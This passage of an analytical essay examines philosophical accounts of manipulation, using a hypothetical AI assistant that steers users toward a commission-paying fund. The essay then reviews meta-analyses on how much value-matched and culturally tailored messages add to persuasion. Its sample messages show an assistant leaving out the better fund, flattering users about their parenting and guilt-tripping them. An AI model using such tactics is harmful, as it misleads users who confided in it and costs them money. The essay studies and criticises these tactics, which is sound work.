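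Renzo also includes cases in which people do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose an assistant frightened the user into choosing Fund A by claiming that Fund B was about to collapse. The family would end up richer, but the assistant would still have interfered with the user's attempt to respond to the real reason for choosing Fund A, which is the fee. Judging the message only by the user's savings would miss this interference.

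### Pressure and weakness of will

Pressure is the main difficulty for accounts based on error. In a 1986 book on informed consent that the encyclopedia quotes, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Nobody has tricked him, yet Faden and her co-authors classify such cases as manipulation because they lie between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies a lot.

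One response is to accept two kinds of manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain what the two kinds have in common. Klenk also points out that developers who want to prevent manipulation would have to specify which kind they mean each time, since a disclaimer that works against concealment may do nothing about pressure.

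In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain manipulative pressure as a way of inducing error. He argues that such pressure works when and because the target acts from weakness of will, which means choosing against one's own better judgment. He counts weak-willed choices, like false beliefs, as mistakes, so he defines manipulation in general as influence that works by inducing mistakes. Suppose the user has decided to compare fees at the weekend. Message 4 makes waiting feel so unpleasant that the user buys Fund B immediately, while still believing it would be better to wait.

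According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen doubts this explanation of pressure, and the doctor's patient shows why one might. He might sensibly decide to accept a harmless drug for the sake of a good relationship with the only doctor in town. If so, he has acted on his better judgment, and Noggle would have to find some other mistake or deny that the doctor manipulated him.

Noggle's 1996 article offers another explanation, which may suit chatbots better. In one of its examples, a man sulks about where to have dinner, although it is his friend's turn to choose, because he wants her to give his wishes more weight than they deserve. That mistake is one of attention and emphasis, and she can make it without her will giving way. A chatbot has few ways to penalize users, who can close the window whenever they like, so its guilt trips probably work mainly by making one feeling seem more important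 than it is.

### Whose standard decides what is a mistake

Philosophers who define manipulation by error disagree about whose standard of error to use. Mills uses the influencer's, as did Noggle in 1996. Suppose an adviser sincerely believes that Fund B is best for parents and tells clients so. On this view she isn't manipulating them, even if she is wrong, because her reasons are good by her own standard. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, under which it matters whether the reasons really are bad. Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

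For an AI assistant, the influencer's standard is hard to apply because someone would first have to establish what the system believes. An objective standard avoids that problem but requires someone else to decide what the user has reason to do. The encyclopedia mentions a warning from Sarah Skwire about this. She criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for seeing manipulation behind purchases they considered irrational, which she thought showed contempt for people poorer than they were.

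Judging a choice by the user's own values avoids part of this problem. A saver who pays an extra 0.9 percentage points a year for a fund that excludes arms manufacturers may not be making a mistake, if avoiding the arms trade matters that much to her. In the fund case, though, the user's own values are enough to show that choosing Fund B would be a mistake, without imposing an outside view of the good life. This method works less well when a person's values conflict, or when the assistant has changed what the person cares about.

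### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Mills, Noggle, Gorin and Renzo all refer to what the manipulator knows, intends or does deliberately. A language model may have no intentions, or none that anyone can identify. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use an example from Marcia Baron to show why manipulation seems to require intent. Baron imagines someone apologising to a friend for having manipulated them without meaning to or realising it. The apology sounds odd, while an apology for accidentally stepping on the friend's foot would not.

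Baron doesn't require a manipulator to plan to mislead, however. In her view, it is enough that they aim to get their way and are reckless about how, and they may not realise that they have this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she never consciously intends that. If she is manipulating her relatives, even human manipulation doesn't require conscious intent.

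The encyclopedia raises the same question about software. An algorithm might try out different content, notifications and page designs, and keep whichever versions lead to more purchases. It could easily settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. The encyclopedia sets out four answers:

1. Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the algorithm can manipulate.
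2. Manipulation requires intention, so the algorithm cannot manipulate.
3. Manipulation in the full sense requires intention, but machines can manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence.
4. Manipulation consists in a lack of concern for how one's influence works, so the algorithm manipulates to the extent that it operates without such concern.

Anyone who gives answer 1 must still rule out accidents. A very tall person may intimidate others just by standing there, and a software fault might hide Fund A from a list, but neither seems to be manipulation. Answer 2 focuses on the people behind the system, who do have intentions. But it is harder to accept if training produces message 4 without anyone asking for it. A user who gives in to the guilt is moved in the same way as if a salesman had written the message, yet on that answer only the salesman's version would be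 manipulation.

Answer 3 is mainly about how to use the word. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest that people might speak as if machines could manipulate even if they literally can't, and ask what purpose the concept should serve. That is a reasonable question for anyone drafting rules, but calling a machine manipulative in this looser sense doesn't settle whether a user has the same complaint against it as against a person.

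The encyclopedia adds a possibility related to answer 4, that the algorithm might be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative methods. A company could then be at fault for message 4 without having wanted or foreseen it. This may be hard to apply where many people share responsibility. Massimiliano Cappuccio and his co-authors, in the same volume as Pepp, argue that when systems maximise engagement, manipulation can emerge that nobody's intentions explain, somewhat like the result of collective action.

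### Indifference to reasons

Klenk has developed answer 4 in the most detail. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he defines an action as manipulative if the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk originally called this disregard "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he switched to "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan carefully and are indifferent only to whether the target comes to see real reasons.

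A person can be indifferent to reasons without ill will. Parents may know that a small child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still use whatever gets the child upstairs. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible. His account also counts the guilt trip, the open temptation of a recovering alcoholic and the baby ads as manipulation, which gives it an advantage over the concealment view.

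The definition can apply to machines because an influence can have a function even if nobody intends each instance of it. Klenk's example is a "watch next video" button, which is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to show them why the next video is worth their time. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, he requires that the influence be non-accidental rather than intentional. This excludes the tall stranger and includes recommender systems and generative AI.

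Suppose a company trains an assistant on sales alone, so that it learns to write whatever sells. The function of every reply is then to sell, so everything the assistant writes to customers is manipulative on Klenk's definition, including its accurate and helpful replies.

This would apply even to message 1 if both funds paid the same commission and thrifty users were more likely to buy when they saw a fee comparison. The sales-trained assistant would then send them message 1, word for word, and the user would get a true and relevant reason and make a good choice. It seems strange to call that manipulation, but less strange if one thinks of a doctor who prescribes whatever pays best and happens to prescribe the right drug. Even though the drug is right, the patient has reason to complain about the doctor, whose next prescription may be harmful. Klenk's definition identifies a fault in the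 process, and that fault may not appear in any particular message.

Klenk recognises that his account may cover too much. Generative AI systems could count as manipulative by nature, which he says would blur the line between their legitimate and illegitimate uses. The account also covers much ordinary selling. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, which is close to Cohen's defence. But if the label applies to nearly every sales conversation, regulators and users can't use it to identify the ones to worry about.

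He also suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference between the two is evidence of manipulation. For message 2 the difference is obvious, since an assistant with that aim would have mentioned Fund A. Message 1 might not differ at all, even if a sales-trained system wrote it. The test would therefore miss some messages that are manipulative by Klenk's definition. That may make the test more useful than the definition for protecting users from bad advice, provided that the tester checks many conversations.

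### The four messages under each account

The table below assumes message 1 comes from an assistant whose developer built it to help users compare funds. The other three messages come from an assistant whose owner set it up to sell Fund B, knows both fees and doesn't disclose the commission. "Yes" means the message is manipulative.

| Account | Message 1: fee comparison | Message 2: Fund A left out | Message 3: "good parents" | Message 4: guilt |
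|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Hidden intention (Belohrad) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad reasons (Mills) | No | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake (Noggle, Barnhill) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to respond to reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure (Faden and co-authors) | No | No | Slightly | Yes |
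| Indifference (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The concealment view is least convincing on message 4, where the use of guilt is obvious. Its verdict on message 3 is doubtful for a similar reason, since most adults can recognise flattery about parenting if they stop to think. Message 2 doesn't count as pressure, but it could still be manipulative, because philosophers who discuss pressure mostly treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

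The concealment view's verdict on message 2 depends on what the user could easily find out. Anyone who searched for similar funds would find Fund A in a few minutes, but it would be much harder to discover that the assistant had left it out to earn a commission. The verdict of Mills's account is also uncertain, because more than doubling one's money is a good reason to invest in Fund B rather than leave the money in a drawer. It becomes a bad reason only when the assistant uses it to answer the question of where to invest.

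A small change to the case separates the accounts further. If the assistant added "We earn a commission on Fund B", its owner's intention would no longer be hidden, and Belohrad would have little to object to. The user still wouldn't know about Fund A, so the message would still induce a mistake. It would also still be worded to sell Fund B rather than to show the user the relevant reasons.

A human adviser who has never heard of Fund A might write message 2 in good faith. She doesn't know that her reason is bad, she isn't trying to induce a mistake, and she chooses her words to show the client why the fund seems suitable. Mills, Noggle and Klenk would all say that she isn't manipulating him. Her advice is poor, and he may have a complaint about her competence.

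Finally, suppose the assistant learned to write message 2 because, during training, replies that mentioned Fund A led to fewer sales of Fund B. Nobody at the company decided to conceal Fund A, and the model may have no beliefs about either fund. Accounts that require knowledge or intent would treat this case like the honest adviser's. But the adviser left out Fund A through ignorance, whereas the assistant left it out because doing so sold more of Fund B. Klenk's account and the view that designers are to blame for taking too little care both distinguish the two cases.

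## The view that the seller's conflict of interest makes the difference

The honest adviser who has never heard of Fund A and the assistant that learned to leave it out can send the same message, but only the assistant's owner earns a commission from it. Several philosophers and lawyers therefore judge persuasion mainly by the relationship between the two sides and what the persuader could gain, and less by what happens in the listener's mind. In the simplest version of this view, value-matching becomes manipulation when there is a conflict of interest, meaning that the persuader gains from a choice that may be worse for the person persuaded.

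### The terms of a relationship

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan begins with Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends take over the job and even pay him for the chance. Tom misleads them about his own enthusiasm, but they know what whitewashing involves and can leave whenever they like. Greenspan thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because of "unfair terms of social exchange", something like price-fixing, in which the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice.

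How much power is fair depends on the relationship. A teacher may play down the problems in her subject to get beginners interested, and a friend may keep steering the conversation away from someone's misfortunes, because people allow teachers and friends to do this. Greenspan contrasts them with a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, on the grounds that he could have assigned a worse one. His staff may recognise what he is doing, but he has made it impossible to discuss who is doing what for whom. An undisclosed commission has a similar effect, except that the user can't recognise what is happening.

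Greenspan also discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which says that trust is appropriate if it would survive learning the other party's motives, including which of one's own traits the other is relying on. A user who learned that the assistant was relying on their love for the children to earn a commission would presumably stop trusting it. But knowing the motives doesn't always remove the complaint. In one of Greenspan's cases, a professor known for high standards has to chair a tenure committee because her colleagues don't want to be seen criticising the candidate. She may understand this, and even agree with them about the candidate, and still resent being their puppet.

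A manipulator can use almost any virtue to make a person feel unable to refuse. Greenspan quotes the charity slogan "You can help this child, or you can turn the page" and asks what would happen if the advertisement could single out one reader. An assistant that remembers its users can direct an appeal at one of them in this way.

### Why an assistant differs from a billboard

Jongepier and Klenk compare online persuasion to "billboards that follow us around" and change with the viewer. An assistant trusted as an adviser differs even from these billboards because people confide in it. In the fund case, the user revealed a concern for the children while asking for help with other things, and presumably expected the assistant to use what it learned to help. When the assistant uses that concern to sell Fund B, it uses what the user confided against them.

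The seller's gain is also harder to see. A poster for Fund B carries the fund company's name, and people know why the company put it up. The assistant recommends Fund B in the same tone it uses to explain boiler repairs, and nothing in the reply reveals the commission.

Private messages are also harder for other people to challenge. A rival can answer a poster and a journalist can check it, but an assistant might tell a thrifty parent that Fund B builds something for the children and tell an ambitious bachelor that successful people choose Fund B, and neither would see the other's message.

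The labelled ads now in ChatGPT are closer to the poster. A sponsored agent falls in between, because users know that a business is paying for it but still confide in it and can't see what it tells other people.

### Manipulation and other rights

The philosopher Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her Reductive View is that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Parmer (2024) describes several of her examples while arguing against her in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the high prices of the suits make him willing to pay more for a sweater. Gibert thinks the saleswoman has not wronged him, even though his reasoning gets worse, because she violates none of his rights.

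Anyone who condemns message 2 on this view has to identify the right it infringes. Gibert suggests a candidate in another example. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue and date her instead. Gibert says that Tom has a right not to be misled. Message 2 similarly contains true statements that invite a false conclusion.

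Parmer objects that this is ad hoc because, without a general theory of people's rights against interference, a defender can invent a right whenever a case looks bad. He adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, so Gibert must explain why they are mistaken about what they object to. The charge that rights are being invented is weaker in the fund case than in the dating case, because people already accept that an adviser owes a client loyalty and can see why without a theory of manipulation.

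The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the opposite approach. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he argues that it is time to recognise a moral right against manipulation itself. He is more cautious about a legal right, which could easily be vague or too broad. He describes some manipulators as thieves and would start by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

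The comparison with theft makes the manipulator's gain important. The law professor Eric Posner also describes manipulation as a way of transferring something from the victim to the manipulator. *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* (Posner, 2016) concludes that the law should provide no remedy where manipulation causes no harm. The fund case shows that a small gain can be reason enough to cause a much larger loss. If the commission is 1% of the amount invested, the owner earns €200 once, while the user ends up about €7,900 poorer after 20 years.

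Sunstein's first targets would probably not include message 2. A ban on hidden terms might force the assistant to state the 1.2% fee, but the assistant could still leave out Fund A.

*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) gives two grounds for the moral right not to be manipulated. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfare ground is that manipulators replace the choices of people who usually know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. The welfare argument is weaker against an assistant that has months of the user's conversations and both funds' fees, because it may have enough information to choose well for the user. The worry is that its owner profits when it chooses badly, so here the welfare argument depends heavily on the conflict of interest.

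### Finding each person's weak points

In 1999, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that competition would push sellers to exploit the predictable errors psychologists had found in human judgment. Ryan Calo extended the argument in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). A shop that charges €9.99 instead of €10 relies on a weakness it expects in most customers. Calo worried that a firm dealing with people through software can discover how and when a particular customer fails to choose carefully, and design the whole encounter around that. He suggested, among other things, letting people pay for services with money, so that firms would have less reason to exploit them.

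Sellers can know more about their customers without harming them. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025), in *Algorithmic Harm*, expect algorithms to help well-informed consumers get what they want, but to harm people who lack information or have biases such as unrealistic optimism. The user in the fund case might need to learn only that Fund A exists in order to choose well.

Jiahong Chen and Lucas Miotto discuss real-time profiling in Jongepier and Klenk's collection. This kind of profiling tracks passing states, such as mood, stress or hunger, and uses them to influence what a person does next. They cite reports that Uber could estimate how drunk a user was and how much battery the phone had left. Such information could help it charge more when someone badly needed a ride. In their invented example, a social media company called MoodX predicts its users' moods, picks ads to suit them, and sells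 far more as a result.

Chen and Miotto think MoodX commits two wrongs, neither of which requires lying or bypassing anyone's reason. They call one "psychological hijacking," in which MoodX makes users' states of mind serve its own plan. This can happen without anyone intending it, for instance if the board adopts the algorithm knowing only that it raises sales. It is especially bad when the company had other reasonable ways to sell.

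Chen and Miotto call the other wrong a "gateway wrong". By learning to act on users' moods, MoodX turns those moods into weaknesses that it could later use to exploit users or discriminate against them. This puts users at risk even if they ignore every ad. Making a friend also gives someone new ways to hurt you, but Chen and Miotto reply that genuine friends treat each other as equals, and that the vulnerability is only a by-product of friendship.

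A sense of duty to one's children lasts longer than a mood, so message 2 isn't real-time profiling. It would be if the assistant waited to send it until an evening when the user was upset about a daughter leaving home. But the idea of hijacking fits message 2 whenever it is sent, because the seller is using the user's devotion to the children to make a sale. The gateway argument applies too, since an owner who can use that devotion to sell a fund can also use it to sell life insurance or private tutoring.

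### A duty of loyalty and its critics

If the wrong is a betrayal of trust, one remedy is to require loyalty. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act in someone else's interest. In 2016, the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should count as "information fiduciaries" and owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. People depend on these companies, give them sensitive information and can't easily check how they use it, much as patients depend on doctors. The duties were meant to stop companies from inviting trust and then betraying it, while still allowing advertising and some profit from data. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave an example with the same structure as the fund case. A mapping app sends a driver past a pancake restaurant, and calls this the best route, because the restaurant chain paid for it.

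Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising for its income often profits from things that are bad for its users. Doctors, by contrast, don't earn most of their income by helping other businesses sell things to their patients. A duty of loyalty would therefore have to be either weak enough to leave the business model alone or strong enough to threaten it. They also feared that the idea would distract from structural reforms to these markets, including stronger competition policy.

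Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law, so a legal duty to users would limit how they could pursue profit. This deals with the clash between duties, but it doesn't settle how strong the duty to users should be. The owner of an assistant that recommends funds could hardly promise loyal advice while setting it up to favour whichever fund pays a commission.

### Manipulation without a conflict, and conflict without manipulation

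The simplest version of the view fails because a conflict of interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Suppose an assistant that earns nothing from either fund tells the user, "Every week you put off Fund A is a week you've let your children down." Following this advice would make the family richer, but the guilt trip still seems objectionable.

Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, quotes a real case in which nobody was selling anything. During the Second World War, John Rawls heard a Lutheran pastor tell American troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese fire. Rawls thought the pastor was trying to comfort the soldiers, and rebuked him for using Christian doctrine that way. Sunstein treats the sermon as a lie rather than manipulation. Still, it was a value-matched appeal, apparently made for the listeners' benefit, and it made Rawls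 very angry.

Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies to cases of this kind. He argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good adopts your happiness as a goal but doesn't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it: "I am still imposing my end on you." On this account, manipulators still use people, but the seller's profit isn't what makes the difference, because the explanation doesn't depend on the commission.

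Greenspan's account handles these cases better because a person can break the terms of a relationship for the other person's benefit. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may be justified, though another way would have been better. On Greenspan's view, it matters what Tonya has authorised. She would have much less to complain about if she had asked Irving beforehand to do whatever it took. Similarly, a user could ask an assistant to nag them until they opened the savings account.

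Conversely, honest salespeople routinely have conflicts of interest. A surgeon paid per operation gains whenever a patient agrees to surgery, and surgery is often the right choice. A shoe seller on commission may tell a customer that the cheaper pair fits better. If a conflict of interest were enough to make persuasion manipulative, most commerce would count as manipulation, a problem the indifference account also faced.

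One reply is that self-interest makes manipulation worse but isn't what makes an act manipulative. Sunstein took roughly this position in 2016, writing that the ethical objections become very forceful as the manipulator's motives grow "more self-interested or venal", according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. Another reply limits the view to conflicts of interest that the other person can't see, in relationships where that person expects advice. This would exclude the shoe seller, whose customers know they are in a shop.

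A conflict of interest also affects the direction of an assistant's mistakes. An assistant with no stake in the answer will sometimes overlook the better fund, but it has no reason to overlook Fund A more often than Fund B. An assistant trained to earn commissions will tend to err towards Fund B. A user couldn't detect this from a single reply, but across a million conversations it would shift a lot of money into Fund B.

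### Messages 1 and 2

Message 1 is easy to approve when the assistant's owner earns nothing from either fund. But suppose Fund A pays the commission instead of Fund B. The message is still true, and the user still gets the better fund. The owner's interest happens to match the user's, but it would stop matching if someone launched a Fund C that charged 0.1% and paid no commission. A user who learned of the commission could sensibly keep Fund A and start checking the assistant's other recommendations. The user's complaint would be that the commission wasn't disclosed, and the message would still be good advice.

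It matters who sends message 2. By Grice's rule, leaving out Fund A misleads someone who asked for advice, but not someone reading a poster from Fund B's manager. On the relationship view, the assistant has also broken the terms of the exchange by giving a sales pitch in place of advice. This view explains the difference more directly than accounts that focus on the reader's psychology, because both readers end up not knowing about Fund A.

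Disclosing the commission would greatly weaken Greenspan's objection, as it did Belohrad's. A duty of loyalty would also require the assistant to name Fund A and its fee. Fund B's manager would probably have little reason to pay for such a recommendation.

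## How much matching to values and culture adds when people write the messages

In the fund case, appealing to the user's children helps the assistant's owner only if it sells more of Fund B than a plain message would. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of question since the mid-1980s, using messages that people wrote. They typically give some participants a message that fits what those participants care about and others a different message with the same aim, then compare the two groups' attitudes or choices.

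*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments, with about 206,000 participants in 37 countries, on motivational matching, which means fitting a message to a person's motives, including values, goals and identity. In research on volunteering, for example, people who wanted to build relationships responded better to an appeal about networking, while altruists responded better to one about benefits to society. Other experiments matched advertisements to individualistic or collectivistic values, or health messages to whether a person mainly pursues gains or avoids losses.

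On average, matching improved persuasion by r = .20, where r is the correlation between receiving the matched message and moving in the direction it recommends. An r of 0 would mean that matching made no difference. The comparison group also read a persuasive message, so r measures only what matching adds.

### What r = .20 means

Two steps turn this correlation into something easier to picture. The first converts it into d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely individuals differ). For two groups of equal size:

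d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / √0.96 ≈ 0.41

(Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues give 0.40, because their unrounded r is .198.)

The second step picks one person at random from each group and asks how often the one who read the matched message is more persuaded. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two such people averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference favours the matched reader is then:

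Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.29) ≈ 0.61

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The matched reader is therefore more favorable to the product than the unmatched reader 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching did nothing. This doesn't mean that 61% of readers buy the product, or that 11% more of them do, because someone firmly opposed to Fund B may become slightly less opposed after reading the matched message and still not buy it.

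Results also vary widely around the average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' 95% prediction interval, the range in which 95% of future results should fall, ran from −.38 to .66. If results follow a bell curve, as theirs roughly did, about a quarter of comparisons would favour the unmatched message. This variation is a risk for a seller who writes one matched message and sends it to everyone it seems to fit, but it helps a seller who can test many versions, drop the failures and keep those that work unusually well.

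### How far the average applies to a chatbot

In the 702 experiments, the average effect was r = .17 when researchers matched messages to the person and .22 when they matched them to the context, such as a product's usual purpose or a motive they had just brought to participants' minds. An assistant that uses what it has learned about a user's thrift is matching to the person. It could also match to the context by asking about the children just before recommending Fund B.

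The average effect of matching was .17 in studies where researchers measured people's motives directly, usually with a questionnaire, and .14 where they inferred motives from membership of a group such as a nationality. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which is surprising, since guessing from nationality must misclassify many people. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suspect that other differences between the studies hid the benefit of measuring, because the few experiments that tested both methods side by side tended to favour measuring. A chatbot that infers values from months of conversation is probably more accurate than a guess from nationality, but it may be less accurate than a questionnaire.

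Matching had similar effects on attitudes (.21), intentions (.19) and observed behaviour (.18), but a much smaller effect on self-reported behaviour (.08). Many of the studies of self-reported behaviour tried to help smokers quit, which is hard whatever the message, so the .08 may not be a good guide to shopping. Matching worked better for consumer products than for health.

Most of the evidence is about immediate effects. The pooled data include 2,194 results for attitudes on the day people saw the message, nine from between one and six months later, and none after that. The lack of evidence on lasting effects matters more for a campaigner who wants to change minds before an election than for the seller of Fund B, because a user can buy the fund within minutes and then pay its fees for 20 years.

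The average could be too high if researchers published their successes but not their failures. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues therefore compared journal articles with dissertations, which are more likely to include failures. The effects in journals were slightly larger, but not significantly so. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, a common sign of unpublished failures, but the tendency was very weak. The team ran 152 tests in all, covering 11 possible sources of bias. Of the 32 significant results, 18 suggested that the effects were too large and 14 that they were too small.

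Suspiciously, many results also only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in experiments that tested whether two kinds of people responded in opposite ways to two messages. Very few researchers had registered their plans in advance, and almost two-thirds of the studies used students. The average effect is probably real, but it may be somewhat overestimated.

### Gain from the match or harm from the mismatch

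If a matched message persuades people more than another message does, the match may have helped, or the other message may have made people less receptive. For example, if an appeal to liberal values persuades liberals more than an appeal to conservative values does, they may have liked the first appeal, or the second may have annoyed them. A mismatched message appeals to values that the recipient either doesn't share or opposes, and opposition probably hurts persuasion more than indifference does.

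The pooled results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Matched messages had an advantage of r = .30 over messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only .19 over messages that neither fitted nor conflicted, and .17 over a generic message sent to everyone. On a rough reading, more than a third of the gap between matched and conflicting messages arises because conflicting messages persuade less than neutral ones. This is only suggestive, because the figures come from different studies on different subjects.

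Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the two effects in a pair of experiments. In the first, 689 Americans said what they would want from volunteering, such as learning something or advancing a career, and then imagined visiting a recycling centre that needed volunteers. Everyone read a mostly favourable description with a few drawbacks. For most participants, the drawbacks threatened a particular motive, such as a supervisor who might give volunteers inaccurate information, which would bother anyone who wanted to learn. A neutral group read about more general drawbacks, such as days that were less pleasant than the tour.

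On a seven-point scale, willingness to volunteer averaged 4.9 in the neutral group, 4.0 among people who read about a threat to one of their less important motives, and 3.5 among those who read about a threat to an important one. But the experiment tests more than framing, because someone who volunteers in order to learn has a good reason to avoid a place where the supervisor gives out false information.

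The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, addresses the question more directly. They showed 1,101 Americans from across the political spectrum one of three advertisements for an invented charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised meetings with community leaders. The advertisements also described the charity's goals in openly political terms.

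Among moderate liberals, the conservative advertisement lowered attitudes towards the charity by 1.05 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, while the liberal advertisement raised them by only 0.07. Without the neutral version, researchers would have seen only a gap of 1.12 standard deviations and might have attributed all of it to matching, although the mismatch caused about 94% of it. Matching clearly beat the neutral message only among people with strong political views. The mismatch also made people more willing to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering.

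Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that they designed the messages to provoke such reactions, in a country where the two political camps often define themselves against each other. The charity's programmes also differed between versions, so some participants may have disliked the programmes and not just the framing. Few savers would take offence at thrift or family, so the near-zero benefit of matching in this experiment may not carry over to investment advice. Still, an assistant's owner has to compare a family-themed message with an ordinary one, not with one that insults the user's values, so the .17 advantage over generic messages is a better guide to what matching adds than the .30.

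### Moral reframing

Moral reframing is a form of motivational matching that uses moral values. In Feinberg and Willer's purity experiment, the comparison group read a message that urged them to care for nature and protect it from harm (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023, *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*). Compared with that message, the purity message improved conservatives' environmental attitudes and increased their support for environmental laws and their belief in global warming. A later study in Turkey repeated the result for environmental attitudes.

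Other researchers built messages around loyalty and authority as well as purity. Psychologists call these three "binding" morals because they hold groups together, and conservatives tend to rely on them more than liberals do. One message, about civic duty and the advice of important leaders, made conservatives more willing to recycle than a message about caring for others did. Another increased conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on their intentions to act or their interest in learning more.

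These results are hard to interpret because the comparison messages appealed to care or fairness, which conservatives may find less convincing than a message with no moral language. Kim and colleagues therefore compared a plain environmental message with three others, one about loyalty, one about authority and one about purity. In a pilot study, between 64% and 70% of readers picked out the intended value from six options. They then tested the messages on 705 Americans in a preregistered study. None of the three narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than the plain message did, either in intentions to conserve or in willingness to receive more information.

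This is a stricter test than most of the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that reframing never works. The three messages began with the same words and ended with the same two sentences, so the moral content was only a small part of the text. A longer argument might have done more. It's also uncertain whether earlier successes came from mismatched messages putting people off. According to Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, mismatched messages in some moral reframing experiments did at least as well as neutral ones. They suggest that conservatives often value fairness and care too, so an appeal to those values may neither excite them nor put them off.

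*Reframing Environmental Messages and the Role of Identity in Wider Appeal* (Chen, 2026) also failed to repeat an earlier success. Participants read an environmental message with a liberal or conservative frame, from a liberal or conservative source. They reacted similarly to both kinds of message, and their own party affiliation was the best predictor of their reactions.

*Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 experiments, found that moral appeals can change attitudes and behaviour, particularly when they match the audience's ideology, but that nonmoral appeals often did as well or better. Some moral appeals reduced engagement among people who knew little about the subject or whose ideology made them resistant. The review's summary gives no pooled effect. The closest figure is the r = .17 from the 2022 meta-analysis for messages matched to the person, a category that includes most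 moral reframing.

Moral appeals can also put shoppers off. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026) reports that an appeal to animal welfare increased interest in buying plant-based meat only among people who were less attached to meat, and backfired among others. An assistant that misjudged a user's values could likewise lose a sale.

In the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact*, the psychologist Sylvia Xu suggests that moral language may threaten people's identities and inflame group conflict on divisive subjects such as climate policy, but work more as a reminder of what is expected on less divisive ones such as paying taxes. She proposes this hypothesis for future research. If it is right, the failures of moral appeals in environmental politics may lead us to underestimate what such an appeal could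 do for a savings fund.

### Matching to culture

Surface cultural tailoring uses a group's language, diet or health statistics, while deep tailoring builds the message on the group's values, norms and religious beliefs. In the fund case, surface tailoring could mean writing to the user in their first language, and deep tailoring could mean arguing from a religious duty to provide for relatives.

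*Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Huang and Shen, pooled 58 comparisons involving about 30,000 people. Culturally tailored messages had an average advantage of r = .12, and deep tailoring worked significantly better than surface tailoring. This gives some support to the idea that appealing to people's values persuades them more than using familiar words and pictures. The messages were all about cancer, though, and people may think about a medical test differently from a purchase.

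The effect is smaller still for tailored health messages in general. *Does tailoring matter?*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues, found an average effect of r = .074 across 57 studies of printed material, with about 58,000 participants. Most of the material was tailored to people's beliefs about health or their past behaviour, not to their values. Both reviews found smaller effects than the 2022 meta-analysis even though they accepted looser comparisons, which would tend to make tailoring look more effective.

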